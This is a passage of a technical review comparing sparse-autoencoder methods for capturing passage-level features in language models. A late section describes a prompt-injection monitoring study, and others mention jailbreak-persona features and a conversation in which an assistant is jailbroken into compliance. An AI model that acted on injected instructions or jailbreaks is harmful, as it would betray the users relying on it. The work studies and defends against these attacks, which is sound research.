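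The second test in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* measures whether past activity helps rebuild the current hidden state. The researchers kept an ordinary SAE fixed and added each feature's activity from $\tau$ tokens earlier to the reconstruction, with one learned weight per feature. On Pythia, this removed 0.89 per cent of the BatchTopK SAE's error at one token and 0.22 per cent at 32. On Gemma, it removed about 0.40 per cent at one token and 0.02 per cent at 16. Activity from the mixed sentences never reduced the error.

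These gains are consistent but tiny. Some may come only from restoring weak activity that the SAE's threshold had cut off, in which case the information was already in the current hidden state.

### A running average for every feature

A Persistent SAE encodes each hidden state as a BatchTopK SAE does, with an average of about 20 features newly active per token. The decoder doesn't use this new activity $a_t$ directly. It uses a running average of it, called the state:

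$$h_t = \lambda\, h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, a_t$$

Each feature has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.999, which starts at 0.5 and changes during training along with the encoder and decoder. With $\lambda = 0$, the feature is an ordinary SAE feature. The factor $1-\lambda$ stops the state from growing without limit. For example, if the new activity stays at 10, the state approaches 10 for every $\lambda$.

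The table shows an invented example of two features, one fast ($\lambda = 0.1$) and one slow ($\lambda = 0.95$), across the photosynthesis sentence. Both have a new activity of 10 on three plant-related words and 0 on the rest.

| Word | New activity | Fast state | Slow state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis | 10 | 9.00 | 0.50 |
| is | 0 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| the | 0 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| process | 0 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
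| by | 0 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| which | 0 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| plants | 10 | 9.00 | 0.87 |
| convert | 0 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| sunlight | 10 | 9.09 | 1.28 |
| into | 0 | 0.91 | 1.22 |
| energy | 0 | 0.09 | 1.16 |

The fast state is almost a copy of the new activity, while the slow state never returns to zero and builds up as more plant words arrive. The slow state also outlasts the topic. If the text turns to tax law and the feature never fires again, the slow state is still 0.46 after 18 words, about the same as its value at "the" in the sentence on photosynthesis. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot reset a state when the subject changes.

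In this example, the update rule alone turns a detector for three words into a signal that is present throughout the sentence. A raised state at "into" is therefore no evidence that the hidden state at "into" represents plant biology. A Temporal SAE has no such average, so when Bhalla and colleagues saw features stay active after their text had ended, that activity had to reflect the hidden states. In a Persistent SAE, the same pattern could be left over from the average.

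The learned $\lambda$ is better evidence about the language model. The decoder has to rebuild the hidden state at "into" from the states. If that hidden state doesn't point towards plant biology, a leftover plant state makes the reconstruction worse, and training lowers $\lambda$. So $\lambda$ should stay high only if the hidden states keep pointing in the feature's direction.

The average reduces reconstruction quality only slightly. The Persistent SAE explained 93 per cent of the variance on Pythia and 73 per cent on Gemma, within one percentage point of BatchTopK. Its decoder has more active states to use, with roughly 475 above zero at each token on Pythia and 560 on Gemma, but most of these are small remainders. With only the 40 largest states, the Persistent SAE still explained 93 per cent on Pythia and 72 per cent on Gemma.

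### Most features forget within a few tokens

On Pythia-160M, the median $\lambda$ is about 0.13, and 19 out of 20 features have a $\lambda$ below about 0.45. At 0.45, only 4 per cent of a feature's activity is left after four tokens. A small number of features decay more slowly. The distribution hardly depended on the starting values, which is some reassurance that it isn't an accident of how the researchers set them. When they forced all features to share one $\lambda$, it fell to about 0.04, which leaves almost no memory of earlier tokens.

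The learned values also agree with the persistence measure. For groups of features with a higher $\lambda$, the signal along the features' directions lasted longer in the hidden states.

Even the slow features fade quickly relative to the length of a passage. The paper lists five for Gemma, with labels such as "terms related to cosmology and advanced scientific concepts", whose $\lambda$ ranges from 0.77 to 0.92. Their activity falls to about a third in 4 to 12 tokens, which is the length of a phrase or a short sentence. A Pythia feature for weather and climate has a $\lambda$ of only 0.38 and loses 99 per cent of its activity within five tokens. The paper lists it among the slowest 1 per cent, but by its own figures the feature is outside the slowest 5 per cent. An earlier version described the same list as the top 10 per cent, which is probably right.

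A feature with a short memory can still be related to the whole passage. An ideal plant-biology feature would be active at every word of the photosynthesis sentence because the encoder would detect the topic anew at each one. Such a feature needs no memory, and a low $\lambda$ would help it respond quickly at the first word. So $\lambda$ measures what past activity adds to what the encoder already detects at the current token. It should be highest for features that fire only intermittently even though the signal in the hidden state continues.

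Two further experiments varied the training conditions. In one, the researchers lengthened the training sequences on Pythia-160M from 32 to 512 tokens. The median $\lambda$ rose only from 0.12 to 0.15 and the 95th percentile from 0.39 to 0.50, and they conclude that the timescales are stable. That is true of most features, but it is unsurprising, because features that last no more than five tokens don't need a 512-token sequence. The slowest 1 per cent of features might benefit from longer sequences, but these percentiles don't cover them.

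Model size made more difference. Across seven Pythia models, the median $\lambda$ rose from 0.13 in the smallest, with 160 million parameters, to 0.34 in the largest, with 12 billion. The trend was similar when the researchers added two Gemma models and a Llama model. The researchers suggest that larger models have more capacity to follow long contexts. Dictionary size could also explain the trend, because all ten dictionaries had 16,384 features. A dictionary of that size may be coarser for a large model than for a small one, and coarse features would be expected to last longer because they cover more words. Increasing dictionary size along with model size would test this.

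### Tracking the subject of a text

To see whether slow features follow a topic, the researchers joined passages from exam questions on different subjects and trained a linear probe to predict the current subject at every token. They tested the probe on questions that were not in the training data, which avoids a doubt that applies to the subject probes for Temporal SAEs. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a token from a given subject above one from another subject, where 0.5 is chance.

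With only the slowest 1 per cent of features (164), the probe reached about 0.8 on both models. Choosing features by how strongly they respond to each subject did only slightly better, and it requires the labels. With all 16,384 features, the probe reached 0.83 on Gemma, so the slowest 164 contain most of the subject information it could find in the dictionary.

The researchers also added a running average to an already trained BatchTopK SAE, with either the same $\lambda$ for all features or a learned $\lambda$ for each. They did not change the encoder, so the features were still those of an ordinary SAE. The table gives the results for Gemma, with a decoder refitted to each average.

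| Features | Order of selection | Variance explained | AUC, 1% of features | AUC, 10% | AUC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no average | Random | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Average added, λ = 0.5 | Random | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Average added, λ = 0.9 | Random | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Average added, λ = 0.99 | Random | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Average added, λ learned | Slowest first | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
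| Persistent SAE | Random | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | Slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The paper claims that the Persistent SAE outperforms all of these baselines. That is true for small sets of features, but when all features are used, the best subject tracker in the table is an ordinary SAE averaged with $\lambda = 0.9$, which scores 0.91. Anyone who only wants to know the subject of a text can therefore do better by averaging ordinary features over roughly the last ten tokens. The longer average, with $\lambda = 0.99$, did worse, perhaps because it carries too much of the previous subject across each join. However, the longer averages are useless for reconstruction.

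The Persistent SAE adds concentration. Its slowest 1 per cent of features reach 0.80, while the comparable set from the SAE with $\lambda$ learned afterwards reaches only 0.56. Both use the same update rule and order of selection, so the difference should come from training the encoder together with the timescales, which changes what the slow features detect. However, the researchers fitted the later averages on 890,000 tokens, compared with about 500 million for the Persistent SAE, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

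The comparison with random features is much less informative. An ordinary SAE has about 20 active features per token out of 16,384, so a random sample of 164 features includes only 0.2 active ones on average. At most tokens, none of the sampled features are active, so a score near chance is almost guaranteed. A fairer comparison would have chosen the ordinary SAE's features by their response to each subject, as the researchers did for the Persistent SAE.

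### New activity and its average

The paper also compares slow features before and after averaging, on the same sequence of four exam sentences that it used to compare methods. Before averaging, the slow features' new activity was hardly more similar within a subject (0.17) than across subjects (0.14). After averaging, their states were more similar within a subject by 0.57.

Nearly all of the separation in this sequence therefore comes from the running average. Some of it would probably appear even if the features had no connection with the subject, because the averages for neighbouring tokens share most of their inputs. The probe is better evidence of a connection, because it has to identify the subject of questions it wasn't trained on, and averaging can't supply information about the subject if the new activity contains none. Most likely, each token's new activity contains a little information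 about the subject, and the average accumulates it.

The smoothness scores fit this account. On Gemma, the states of slow features scored 0.03, far smoother than any ordinary SAE. Their new activity scored 0.26, more abrupt than the 0.20 of the fast features. So the slow features fire in isolated jumps rather than steadily through a passage, and the average then smooths those jumps. This matches the scattered firing that Der and colleagues describe, and an average helps most when firing is scattered.

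One could find out how much of the topic the language model itself holds between these jumps by repeating the persistence measure for slow features, leaving out the later tokens where a feature fires again.

### Nouns, commas and labels

The researchers sorted the features into five groups by $\lambda$ and counted how often each group fires on different kinds of word, relative to how common those words are. Fast features fired disproportionately on nouns, and slow features on punctuation and conjunctions. This adds to the earlier evidence that models gather context at punctuation, although the counts alone don't show whether this firing depends on the topic.

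The listed examples look different. Fast features have labels such as "the word 'In' at the beginning of sentences" and "SQL commands related to table creation", while slow features are labeled with topics. The highlighted words in the slow features' excerpts are mostly content words, such as "colorectal cancer cases". Both findings could be true of the same features, because the labels come from the strongest activity, while the counts also include weak activity. A feature for cancer research might fire strongly on "colorectal cancer" and weakly on many commas in the same article.

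If so, its label would predict the wrong tokens, and the automated interpretability scores are indeed lower for slow features. The slowest 1 per cent average 0.84 on Pythia and 0.79 on Gemma, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for the fastest half. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the test, which checks activity token by token. A label like "cosmology" doesn't help much in predicting which words of an article on cosmology will activate the feature.

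That explanation is plausible, but the scores would also be lower if some slow features had no clear meaning. The test used the new activity instead of the state to keep the comparison with ordinary SAEs fair. Scoring the same labels against the state, over whole passages, would help decide between the two explanations. It would also show how typical the listed examples are. The researchers picked only features that scored above 0.85, and the average slow feature on Gemma scores lower than that.

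### Subjects as groups of features

Groups of features may represent a passage's subject better than single slow features do. For each feature, the researchers found the eight others that most often fire within 16 tokens of it. On Pythia, some of these groups clearly matched a topic, such as sport, clinical studies or family.

They then took a 256-token passage on one subject and followed it with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. On Gemma, the partners of the features that had fired in the first passage were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. The features themselves showed a smaller difference, and random features with similar timescales and frequencies showed none. The researchers conclude that information about the subject is spread across groups of features.

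Two documents on biology also share many words, so a group of word detectors would pass this test, as it might in the topic models of Zheng and colleagues. Still, the result makes it less likely that a typical Persistent SAE has a single feature that detects plant biology on its own.

The partners helped little with reconstruction. When the researchers let a feature's past activity also add the directions of other features, partners helped less than features whose directions were close to the original feature's. A hidden state seems to retain a past feature mostly along that feature's own direction, which supports giving each feature a separate memory.

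### A signal that has to last

The paper's last study is about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or other text that an AI agent will read. The agent may act on it only much later, so a monitor has to retain the warning. The researchers took transcripts of agents based on Llama 3.3 70B and ran them through Gemma 2 2B as an outside monitor. They used only attacks that had failed, because a harmful action in the transcript would have revealed the attack.

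Probes trained at the end of the untrusted text, on either ordinary SAE features or the new activity of the Persistent SAE, detected injections with 94 to 97 per cent accuracy. Their accuracy fell towards chance when they were applied up to 350 tokens later. Probes trained on the states of the slowest 1 per cent of features stayed informative for longer.

A running average would probably do this to some extent, but the study doesn't include a comparison with averages added after training, which would show how much. If most slow features resemble the listed ones, the average can't explain everything. With a $\lambda$ of 0.92, almost no activity is left after 100 tokens, and keeping a fifth of the activity for 350 tokens takes a $\lambda$ above 0.995. Either a few features have a $\lambda$ that high, or some features fire again later in the transcript. If they fire again, Gemma's hidden states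 would still contain a trace of the injection.

The steering experiment tests the model more directly. The researchers asked Gemma at various points whether to flag the transcript, and shifted its hidden state at the end of the question along a direction built from the probe's most important features. The direction built from slow features moved the answer towards "yes" at every point, while the directions built from fast features and ordinary SAEs had almost no effect or moved it the other way. The shift doesn't use the running average, so Gemma's answer must depend to some degree on the slow-feature direction.

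Moving an answer towards "yes" doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, and without help Gemma could hardly tell attacked transcripts from harmless ones (AUC 0.51). The intervention also changed only the monitor's judgement of finished transcripts. The researchers didn't test whether the same directions would affect the original agent's behaviour.

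## Features learned from the average of a conversation turn

Der and colleagues average the hidden states over a whole turn (one message from the user or one reply from the assistant) and train an SAE on that average. The SAE then gives one list of features for the turn and none for its individual tokens. A Persistent SAE instead encodes each hidden state and then averages the resulting activity.

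They averaged over the turn partly to reduce the number of feature activities. With 128 active features per token, an ordinary SAE produces 128,000 feature activities for a 1,000-token reply, whereas a turn-averaged SAE produces about 128 for a reply of any length. The researchers also summarise the method in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), where they complain that many ordinary features are "boring" because they concern syntax or the choice of particular tokens. Its editors ask readers to treat the collection's contents like early results shared at a lab meeting.

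### What an average keeps

For a turn $T$ with $|T|$ tokens, the input and the training loss are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar{x} - \hat{\bar{x}} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{\bar{x}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the average. Nothing else changes, because the average of many hidden states has as many numbers as a single one.

In an invented example, each hidden state has three numbers. The first stands for plant biology, the second is positive for nouns and negative for other words, and the third responds only to the word "sunlight".

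| Word | Plant biology | Noun or not | "Sunlight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| plants | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| convert | 2 | −5 | 0 |
| sunlight | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| into | 2 | −5 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **0** | **2** |

The topic was the weakest signal at "sunlight", but averaging leaves it at full strength. The difference between nouns and other words cancels out, and the signal for "sunlight" shrinks from 8 to 2. In a turn of 160 tokens that contained the word only once, it would shrink to 0.05. Tamkin and colleagues split a neuron's activity into waves, and the average is the slowest of these, so training on it is equivalent to applying a very strict low-pass filter.

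An unsteady signal can survive averaging, because a few strong values can raise the average as much as many moderate ones. Der and colleagues' method therefore avoids their own objection to Temporal SAEs, which concerns scattered firing, but they leave open whether some tokens should get more weight.

A word also stays in the average if it is common enough. In the four-word example, "sunlight" ends up as strong as the topic. *Beyond Token Scale* makes the general objection that an SAE trained to reconstruct an average can still lower its error by representing whatever wording and formatting the average preserves.

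### Rebuilding averages and single tokens

Der and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and took hidden states from about 70 per cent of the way through its layers. They trained their dictionary on 1.58 million assistant replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real conversations between people and chatbots. For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE on the 266 million tokens in the same replies, an average of about 170 tokens per reply. Both dictionaries had 32,768 features.

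They also built two hybrids that keep the token detail. The decoupled version writes each hidden state as the turn's average plus a remainder, $x_t = \bar{x} + (x_t - \bar{x})$, and trains a separate SAE on each part, each with 64 active features. It adds the two outputs to reconstruct a token's hidden state. This makes it hard to study how the two sets of features affect each other. If a researcher removes a turn-level feature by shifting every hidden state in the turn equally, the average shifts by the same amount, so the remainders don't change.

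The nested version is a single SAE with an inner group of features, the first $h$ in the dictionary. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the inner group has a task of its own, which here is to rebuild the average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert \bar{x} - \hat{\bar{x}}_{0:h} \rVert^2$$

All features contribute to $\hat{x}_t$, but only the inner group contributes to $\hat{\bar{x}}_{0:h}$. The researchers tried weights $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 4 and chose 1. The table gives the squared error as a fraction of the input's squared length, so an SAE that always returned zero would score 1.

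| SAE | Features | Error on averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 32,768 | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary | 32,768 | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested, half inner | 16,384 + 16,384 | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Nested, a quarter inner | 8,192 + 24,576 | 0.120 | 0.169 |
| Decoupled | 16,384 + 16,384 | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The nested SAE reconstructs both single tokens and turn averages almost as well as the SAEs trained on only one of the two. Each of those SAEs does badly on the kind of input it wasn't trained on. On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE's error is larger than the error from always outputting zero. On averages, the ordinary SAE's error is almost four times that of the turn-averaged SAE. Der and colleagues explain that an average is unlike anything in the ordinary SAE's training data.

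One likely reason for the high error is that an average contains a little of every feature active anywhere in the turn. With 170 tokens, that could be thousands of faint features, and the ordinary SAE can keep only about 128. If so, the high error doesn't show that the model has turn-level features that the ordinary SAE missed. Training an SAE on averages favors merging features that tend to occur in the same turns, such as detectors for "photosynthesis", "plants" and "sunlight", because the SAE can then use one feature instead of three. The resulting topic need not be present in the hidden state at a single token such as "the".

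The nested SAE offers some evidence against this explanation. When Der and colleagues ran it on single tokens and added up each feature's activity over a turn, about 99 per cent of the 128 strongest features came from the inner group, so these features respond to individual hidden states. However, the inner group also helps to rebuild single tokens during training, so some of its features may have become word detectors. A cleaner test would be to measure how strongly the hidden states at words such as "the" point along the directions from the SAE trained only on turn averages.

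The error scores for averages and for tokens aren't directly comparable either. Whatever all turns have in common survives averaging, and this shared part is easy to reconstruct and makes up a larger share of the average than of a single hidden state. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how misleading scores can be when one part is easy to reconstruct. Its SAEs for the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance, but nearly all of the variance lay along one direction, and the SAEs left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The error of 0.162 on tokens makes such an extreme case unlikely in the data of Der and colleagues, but Delisle and Tan didn't test averages.

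### A wrong answer to a digit puzzle

To compare what the dictionaries reveal about a text, Der and colleagues looked through 316,000 replies held out of training. For the ordinary and nested SAEs, they summed each feature's activity over the reply and took the 128 features with the highest totals. Claude labelled every feature from its 25 strongest examples.

In one conversation, someone asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. Two of the turn-averaged features had the labels "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". The ordinary features concerned digit sums, place values and arithmetic, but not the mistake. The nested SAE, whose inner group also learned from averages, had a feature for incorrect or hallucinated answers to puzzles about words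 and numbers.

An error of this kind is a good test for a passage-level feature, because no single word in the answer is wrong by itself. But the feature may respond to the puzzle rather than the mistake. Chatbots often fail at such puzzles, so a feature for any answer to a digit puzzle would have many wrong answers among its strongest examples, and Claude would reasonably label it a feature for incorrect answers. Two of the examples shown for the first feature are indeed wrong answers to almost the same question, including one that gives 99 as the highest number without a 9. Replacing 95 with 88 and checking whether the feature's activity drops would distinguish the two explanations, but Der and colleagues report no such control.

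The second feature's listed top examples also include this same reply. If Claude saw the reply when it wrote the label, the label partly described the case it later seemed to explain. Another of the feature's examples gives 119 as the largest prime below 100. That error doesn't involve missing digits, so this feature may be closer to a real detector of numerical errors.

In other cases the difference was one of degree. For a playful sentence comparing neurons to a firework show, all three SAEs had features for neuroscience, figurative language and creative writing, but the ordinary SAE's features didn't capture that the sentence was an enthusiastic explanation. For the outline of a blog post on car safety, the turn-averaged features covered the outline's format, automotive advice and regulation. The ordinary features covered the format and little else that was specific, and one of them was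 for the word "design". The researchers picked these examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, so they don't show how often ordinary features miss such things.

The results in an appendix are less one-sided. Qwen answered the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to invent facts confidently or to admit uncertainty, and the researchers ranked features by how much more active they were under the first instruction than under the second. When the first instruction was to be harmful, the top features in both SAEs included ones for jailbroken AI personas, which are characters that users ask a model to play so that it ignores its safety rules. When it was to write poetically, the top features in both included ones for verse.

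For invented facts, the ordinary SAE's top feature was labelled "Preposition/conjunction tokens in fabricated factual narrative contexts". If this label is right, the hidden state at a word like "of" encodes that the surrounding account is made up. That is as good an example as any in this literature of a word without content carrying information about the whole passage. The turn-averaged SAE's top feature was labelled "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", which is nearly the opposite of what the instruction asked for. Either the label is wrong or the feature has little to do with invention.

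### Documents of 30,000 tokens

The average of a long document has the same number of entries as the average of a short reply, so a turn-averaged SAE can encode either. Der and colleagues tried this on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of the average training example. They treated each document as a single turn and show results for two documents, again chosen by hand, from a pool of about 50.

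On a financial report of 26,920 tokens, the turn-averaged features included ones for macroeconomics, investment funds and company earnings. The ordinary SAE's features covered most of the same topics, but not macroeconomics. On a research paper of 30,023 tokens about drawing grass in real time, the turn-averaged features included ones for computer graphics, video games and academic writing, while the ordinary SAE had no feature for computer graphics among its top 128.

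The method evidently isn't limited to the lengths it was trained on. Longer averages should be easier in one respect, since more of the token detail cancels out. But not every feature it lists is a real aspect of the text. All three SAEs had active features for deep learning on the grass paper, and the researchers count deep learning among the aspects the features identify, although the paper is about drawing each blade of grass as a geometric object. The features might respond to technical writing about computing in general, in which case the longer list of aspects would partly reflect labels that are too specific.

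### Recognising a text and describing it

To compare the SAEs systematically, the researchers sampled 2,000 replies and made five lists of feature labels for each reply. One list came from the turn-averaged SAE. The ordinary and nested SAEs each produced two lists, one ranking features by their total activity over the reply and the other by their maximum activity.

The first test measures discrimination, or how well a list identifies its text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received one list and ten replies, nine of them chosen at random, and had to pick the reply the list belonged to. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

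The other tests measure coverage, meaning how fully a list describes the text. For each reply, Claude filled in a form with 24 fields, such as topic, tone, factuality, structure and intended audience. For each of the ten possible pairs of the five lists, Sonnet then compared both lists with the completed form and chose the more complete one. In a variant, it ranked all five lists at once.

The last test used an embedding model instead of a judge. The model turned every field and every feature label into a vector. For each field, the researchers averaged its cosine similarities to the three most similar labels.

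| List | Right text of ten | Pairwise wins | Average rank of five | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Ordinary, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Ordinary, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

Ordinary features ranked by their maximum are best for recognising a text, but turn-averaged features describe it best. Der and colleagues explain that ranking by the maximum brings out rare words, which are often enough to identify a reply, whereas averaging removes them. For example, the label "the word 'design' and its inflected forms" would help a judge find the blog outline among ten texts without showing what kind of text it is.

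Between the first two columns, the turn-averaged list moves from third place to first and the other four keep their order. The rankings are therefore not the reverse of each other, though the paper describes them as opposite. The nested lists do badly in both rankings. This is surprising if training on averages makes a description complete, because half the nested dictionary learned from averages and nearly all of its top features come from that half. The researchers suggest that the nested SAE behaves like a turn-averaged one with half the capacity, but on pairwise wins it also falls far behind the ordinary SAE.

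The discrimination score is also lower than one might expect from a list that captures the topic well. Nine replies picked at random will mostly be about other things, so knowing the subject should usually be enough to find the right one, but in about a quarter of cases the right reply wasn't identified. Some replies, such as greetings and refusals, have hardly any subject, but the turn-averaged lists may also contain many labels that are too general to identify a subject or don't fit the text.

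The turn-averaged list's advantage in coverage was smaller when Sonnet ranked all five lists together than in the pairwise test. In the pairwise test, the turn-averaged list won 88 per cent of its comparisons and the next best list won 67 per cent, a lead of 21 points. When Sonnet saw all five lists together, the turn-averaged list had an average rank of 2.03, which means that it beat 74 per cent of its rivals on average. The next best list beat 66 per cent, so the lead was 8 points.

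The published figures for the direct comparison with ordinary features also differ. In the paper's main text, turn-averaged features beat the maximum list 79.7 per cent of the time. An appendix gives 74.8 per cent for what appears to be the same judge and set-up, and Anthropic gives 77 per cent for turn-averaged against ordinary features. The figures were published without an explanation of the difference.

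The same appendix reports tests of other judges. When the researchers supplied the first words of Sonnet's answer, a common way of getting a fixed format, its choices were close to chance, and turn-averaged features won 49.1 per cent of all their comparisons. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, they won 82.7 per cent when the researchers supplied the first words and 62.7 per cent when they didn't. Der and colleagues conclude that Sonnet is unreliable when they supply the start of its answer. In every other case, the judge chose the turn-averaged features more often, so the direction of the result is fairly secure, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

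The embedding test has the same winner for every number of labels the researchers tried, from one to five. But it relies on labels that Claude wrote under different conditions for the two kinds of feature. For a turn-averaged feature, Claude saw whole replies, each with a single activity value. For an ordinary feature, it saw replies with the most active tokens marked, which encouraged it to describe those tokens. Claude also wrote the forms in general terms, because it was told not to quote or paraphrase the reply. A label about a particular word therefore has little to match in the forms, even when the feature depends on the topic.

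So some of the advantage may come from the labels rather than the features. Relabelling the ordinary features from whole replies, without marking any tokens, would show how much. The researchers acknowledge both the difference in prompts and their reliance on language models throughout.

### One node per feature per turn

Turn-level features also make it easier to trace how one part of a conversation affects another. An attribution graph, a tool developed at Anthropic, has a node for each active feature. Its edges represent the estimated effects of features on other features in later layers or on the model's output. Ordinary graphs have separate nodes for each token, so a graph of a conversation with ten turns and 250 tokens, using SAEs at four layers, has about 128,000 possible nodes. Using one node per feature per turn reduces this to about 5,000.

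Der and colleagues trained new SAEs at four layers for this purpose, on both users' and assistants' turns. The weight of the edge from feature $A$ to feature $B$ is

$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|} \sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,(d_A \cdot g_t)$$

Here $d_A$ is the direction of feature $A$, and $\alpha_{A,t}$ is its activity at token $t$ of its turn $T_A$. The gradient $g_t$ estimates how much $B$'s average input over its own turn changes when the hidden state at $t$ changes slightly. The product $d_A \cdot g_t$ is therefore the effect on $B$ of a small change along $A$'s direction at one token. A turn-averaged feature has the same activity at every token. If that activity is 4 and the effects at three tokens are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the mean effect is 0.2 and the weight is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

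In their first study, the researchers gave the model a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) with 12 unrelated paragraphs. They asked eight questions, each meant to draw on one of the paragraphs. For each question, they measured what share of the system prompt's total effect on the output came from the relevant paragraph, and compared it with that paragraph's share under a neutral request. For "What is 347 multiplied by 28?", the paragraph that asks for worked solutions accounted for 7.0 per cent of the effect, compared with 6.2 per cent under the neutral request. The relevant paragraph's share was higher for all eight questions, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

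These changes are small, and the paper doesn't show whether the relevant paragraph rose more than the other 11. Graphs built from ordinary features, combined by turn, gave almost the same increases. The study suggests that using turn-averaged features loses little here, but it doesn't show that they reveal anything ordinary features miss.

The second study concerns a 14-turn conversation in which an assistant first refuses a user's requests, then complies, and finally produces repetitive nonsense. Automatic pruning reduced the full graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. The researchers then worked backwards from the nonsense to assemble a small graph by hand from what remained. This graph runs from features for safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns, through one for "Jailbreak prompts attempting to override AI safety rules",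 to one for repetitive text. When they tried the same with ordinary features, they found none for jailbreak prompts, and working backwards led them to features for chemical names and the data format JSON.

The first chain is easier to understand, but a graph with 110,000 edges contains so many chains that a person looking for an understandable one will tend to find it. The true cause also doesn't have to be easy to understand, since repetitive output could have more to do with repetition earlier in the conversation than with an attempt to override safety rules.

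A broader test checked individual edges in 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. The researchers took the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, added a unit vector along the source feature's direction at every token of its turn, and measured the change in the target feature. The change almost always had the predicted sign, but its size matched the edge's strength less closely for turn-averaged features than for the others. Ordinary features had the highest rank correlation and nested features the highest linear correlation, and all the correlations fell as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues attribute the weaker result for turn-averaged features to token detail lost in averaging.

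The test itself may also lower the correlations. An edge's weight is proportional to the source feature's activity and is averaged over its turn, but the intervention adds a vector of length 1 at every token, however active the feature is. Two edges with equal weights can therefore have different measured effects even if the gradient is exactly right. This applies to all three kinds of SAE, though perhaps not equally.

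Turn-averaged features also came last on two measures of how much of the model's computation a graph attributes to features rather than to the SAEs' reconstruction errors. The nested SAE came first on both, so it may be the better choice for tracing causes between turns, even though its labels gave poorer descriptions in the judged tests.

All these interventions were measured by their effects on other features, not on what the model writes. For the 14-turn conversation, the obvious next experiment is to remove the jailbreak feature's direction from the earlier turns and see whether the model still ends up writing repetitive nonsense.

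## Features learned from chunks of text and their neighbours

A turn-averaged SAE has to reconstruct its input average, so it also has to represent any information about wording that remains in the average. *Beyond Token Scale* separates how much text a feature covers from what the feature has to predict, and compares SAEs that differ in one or the other.

The researchers cut a billion tokens of the Pile into 2.5 million pairs of neighbouring chunks, each 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens long. They trained five kinds of SAE on hidden states from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each SAE has 65,536 features, of which about 128 are active for an average input. The BatchTopK SAE and the Temporal SAE encode single tokens. Mean-Chunk encodes the average hidden state of a chunk and rebuilds that average. Cross-Chunk encodes the same average but predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, and Joint-Chunk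 both rebuilds the chunk's own average and predicts its neighbour's.

Comparing BatchTopK with Mean-Chunk shows the effect of covering more text, and comparing Mean-Chunk with Cross-Chunk shows the effect of the new target. The first comparison is imperfect because the number of training examples also differs. The same text provides a billion hidden states but only about five million averages.

### Rebuilding a chunk or predicting its neighbour

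Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average hidden states of two neighbouring chunks, and $\hat{y}(\mu)$ the SAE's output when it encodes $\mu$. Leaving out the auxiliary term for inactive features, the losses for one pair are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert^2 \right)$$

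$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left( \frac{\lVert \hat{y}_{\text{self}}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2}{b_{\text{self}}} + \alpha\, \frac{\lVert \hat{y}_{\text{partner}}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2}{b_{\text{partner}}} \right)$$

Joint-Chunk uses all features to rebuild the chunk, but only the first half of the dictionary to predict the neighbour. Each $b$ is the error from always guessing the overall average, which puts the two tasks on the same scale. The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.25$, so rebuilding the chunk gets 80 per cent of the weight.

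An invented example shows why the target matters. Suppose a chunk's average has two numbers, 3 for plant biology and 4 for a particular wording, and the SAE can keep only one. Both numbers average 0 over all text. In the neighbouring chunk, the topic number is still 3, but the wording number is equally likely to be 4 or −4. To rebuild the chunk itself, the SAE should keep the wording, because dropping it gives a squared error of 4² = 16, while dropping the topic gives only 3² = 9. To predict the neighbour, it should keep the topic, which leaves an error of 16 from the unpredictable wording. If it kept the wording instead, its best guess for both numbers would be 0, and the error would be 9 + 16 = 25.

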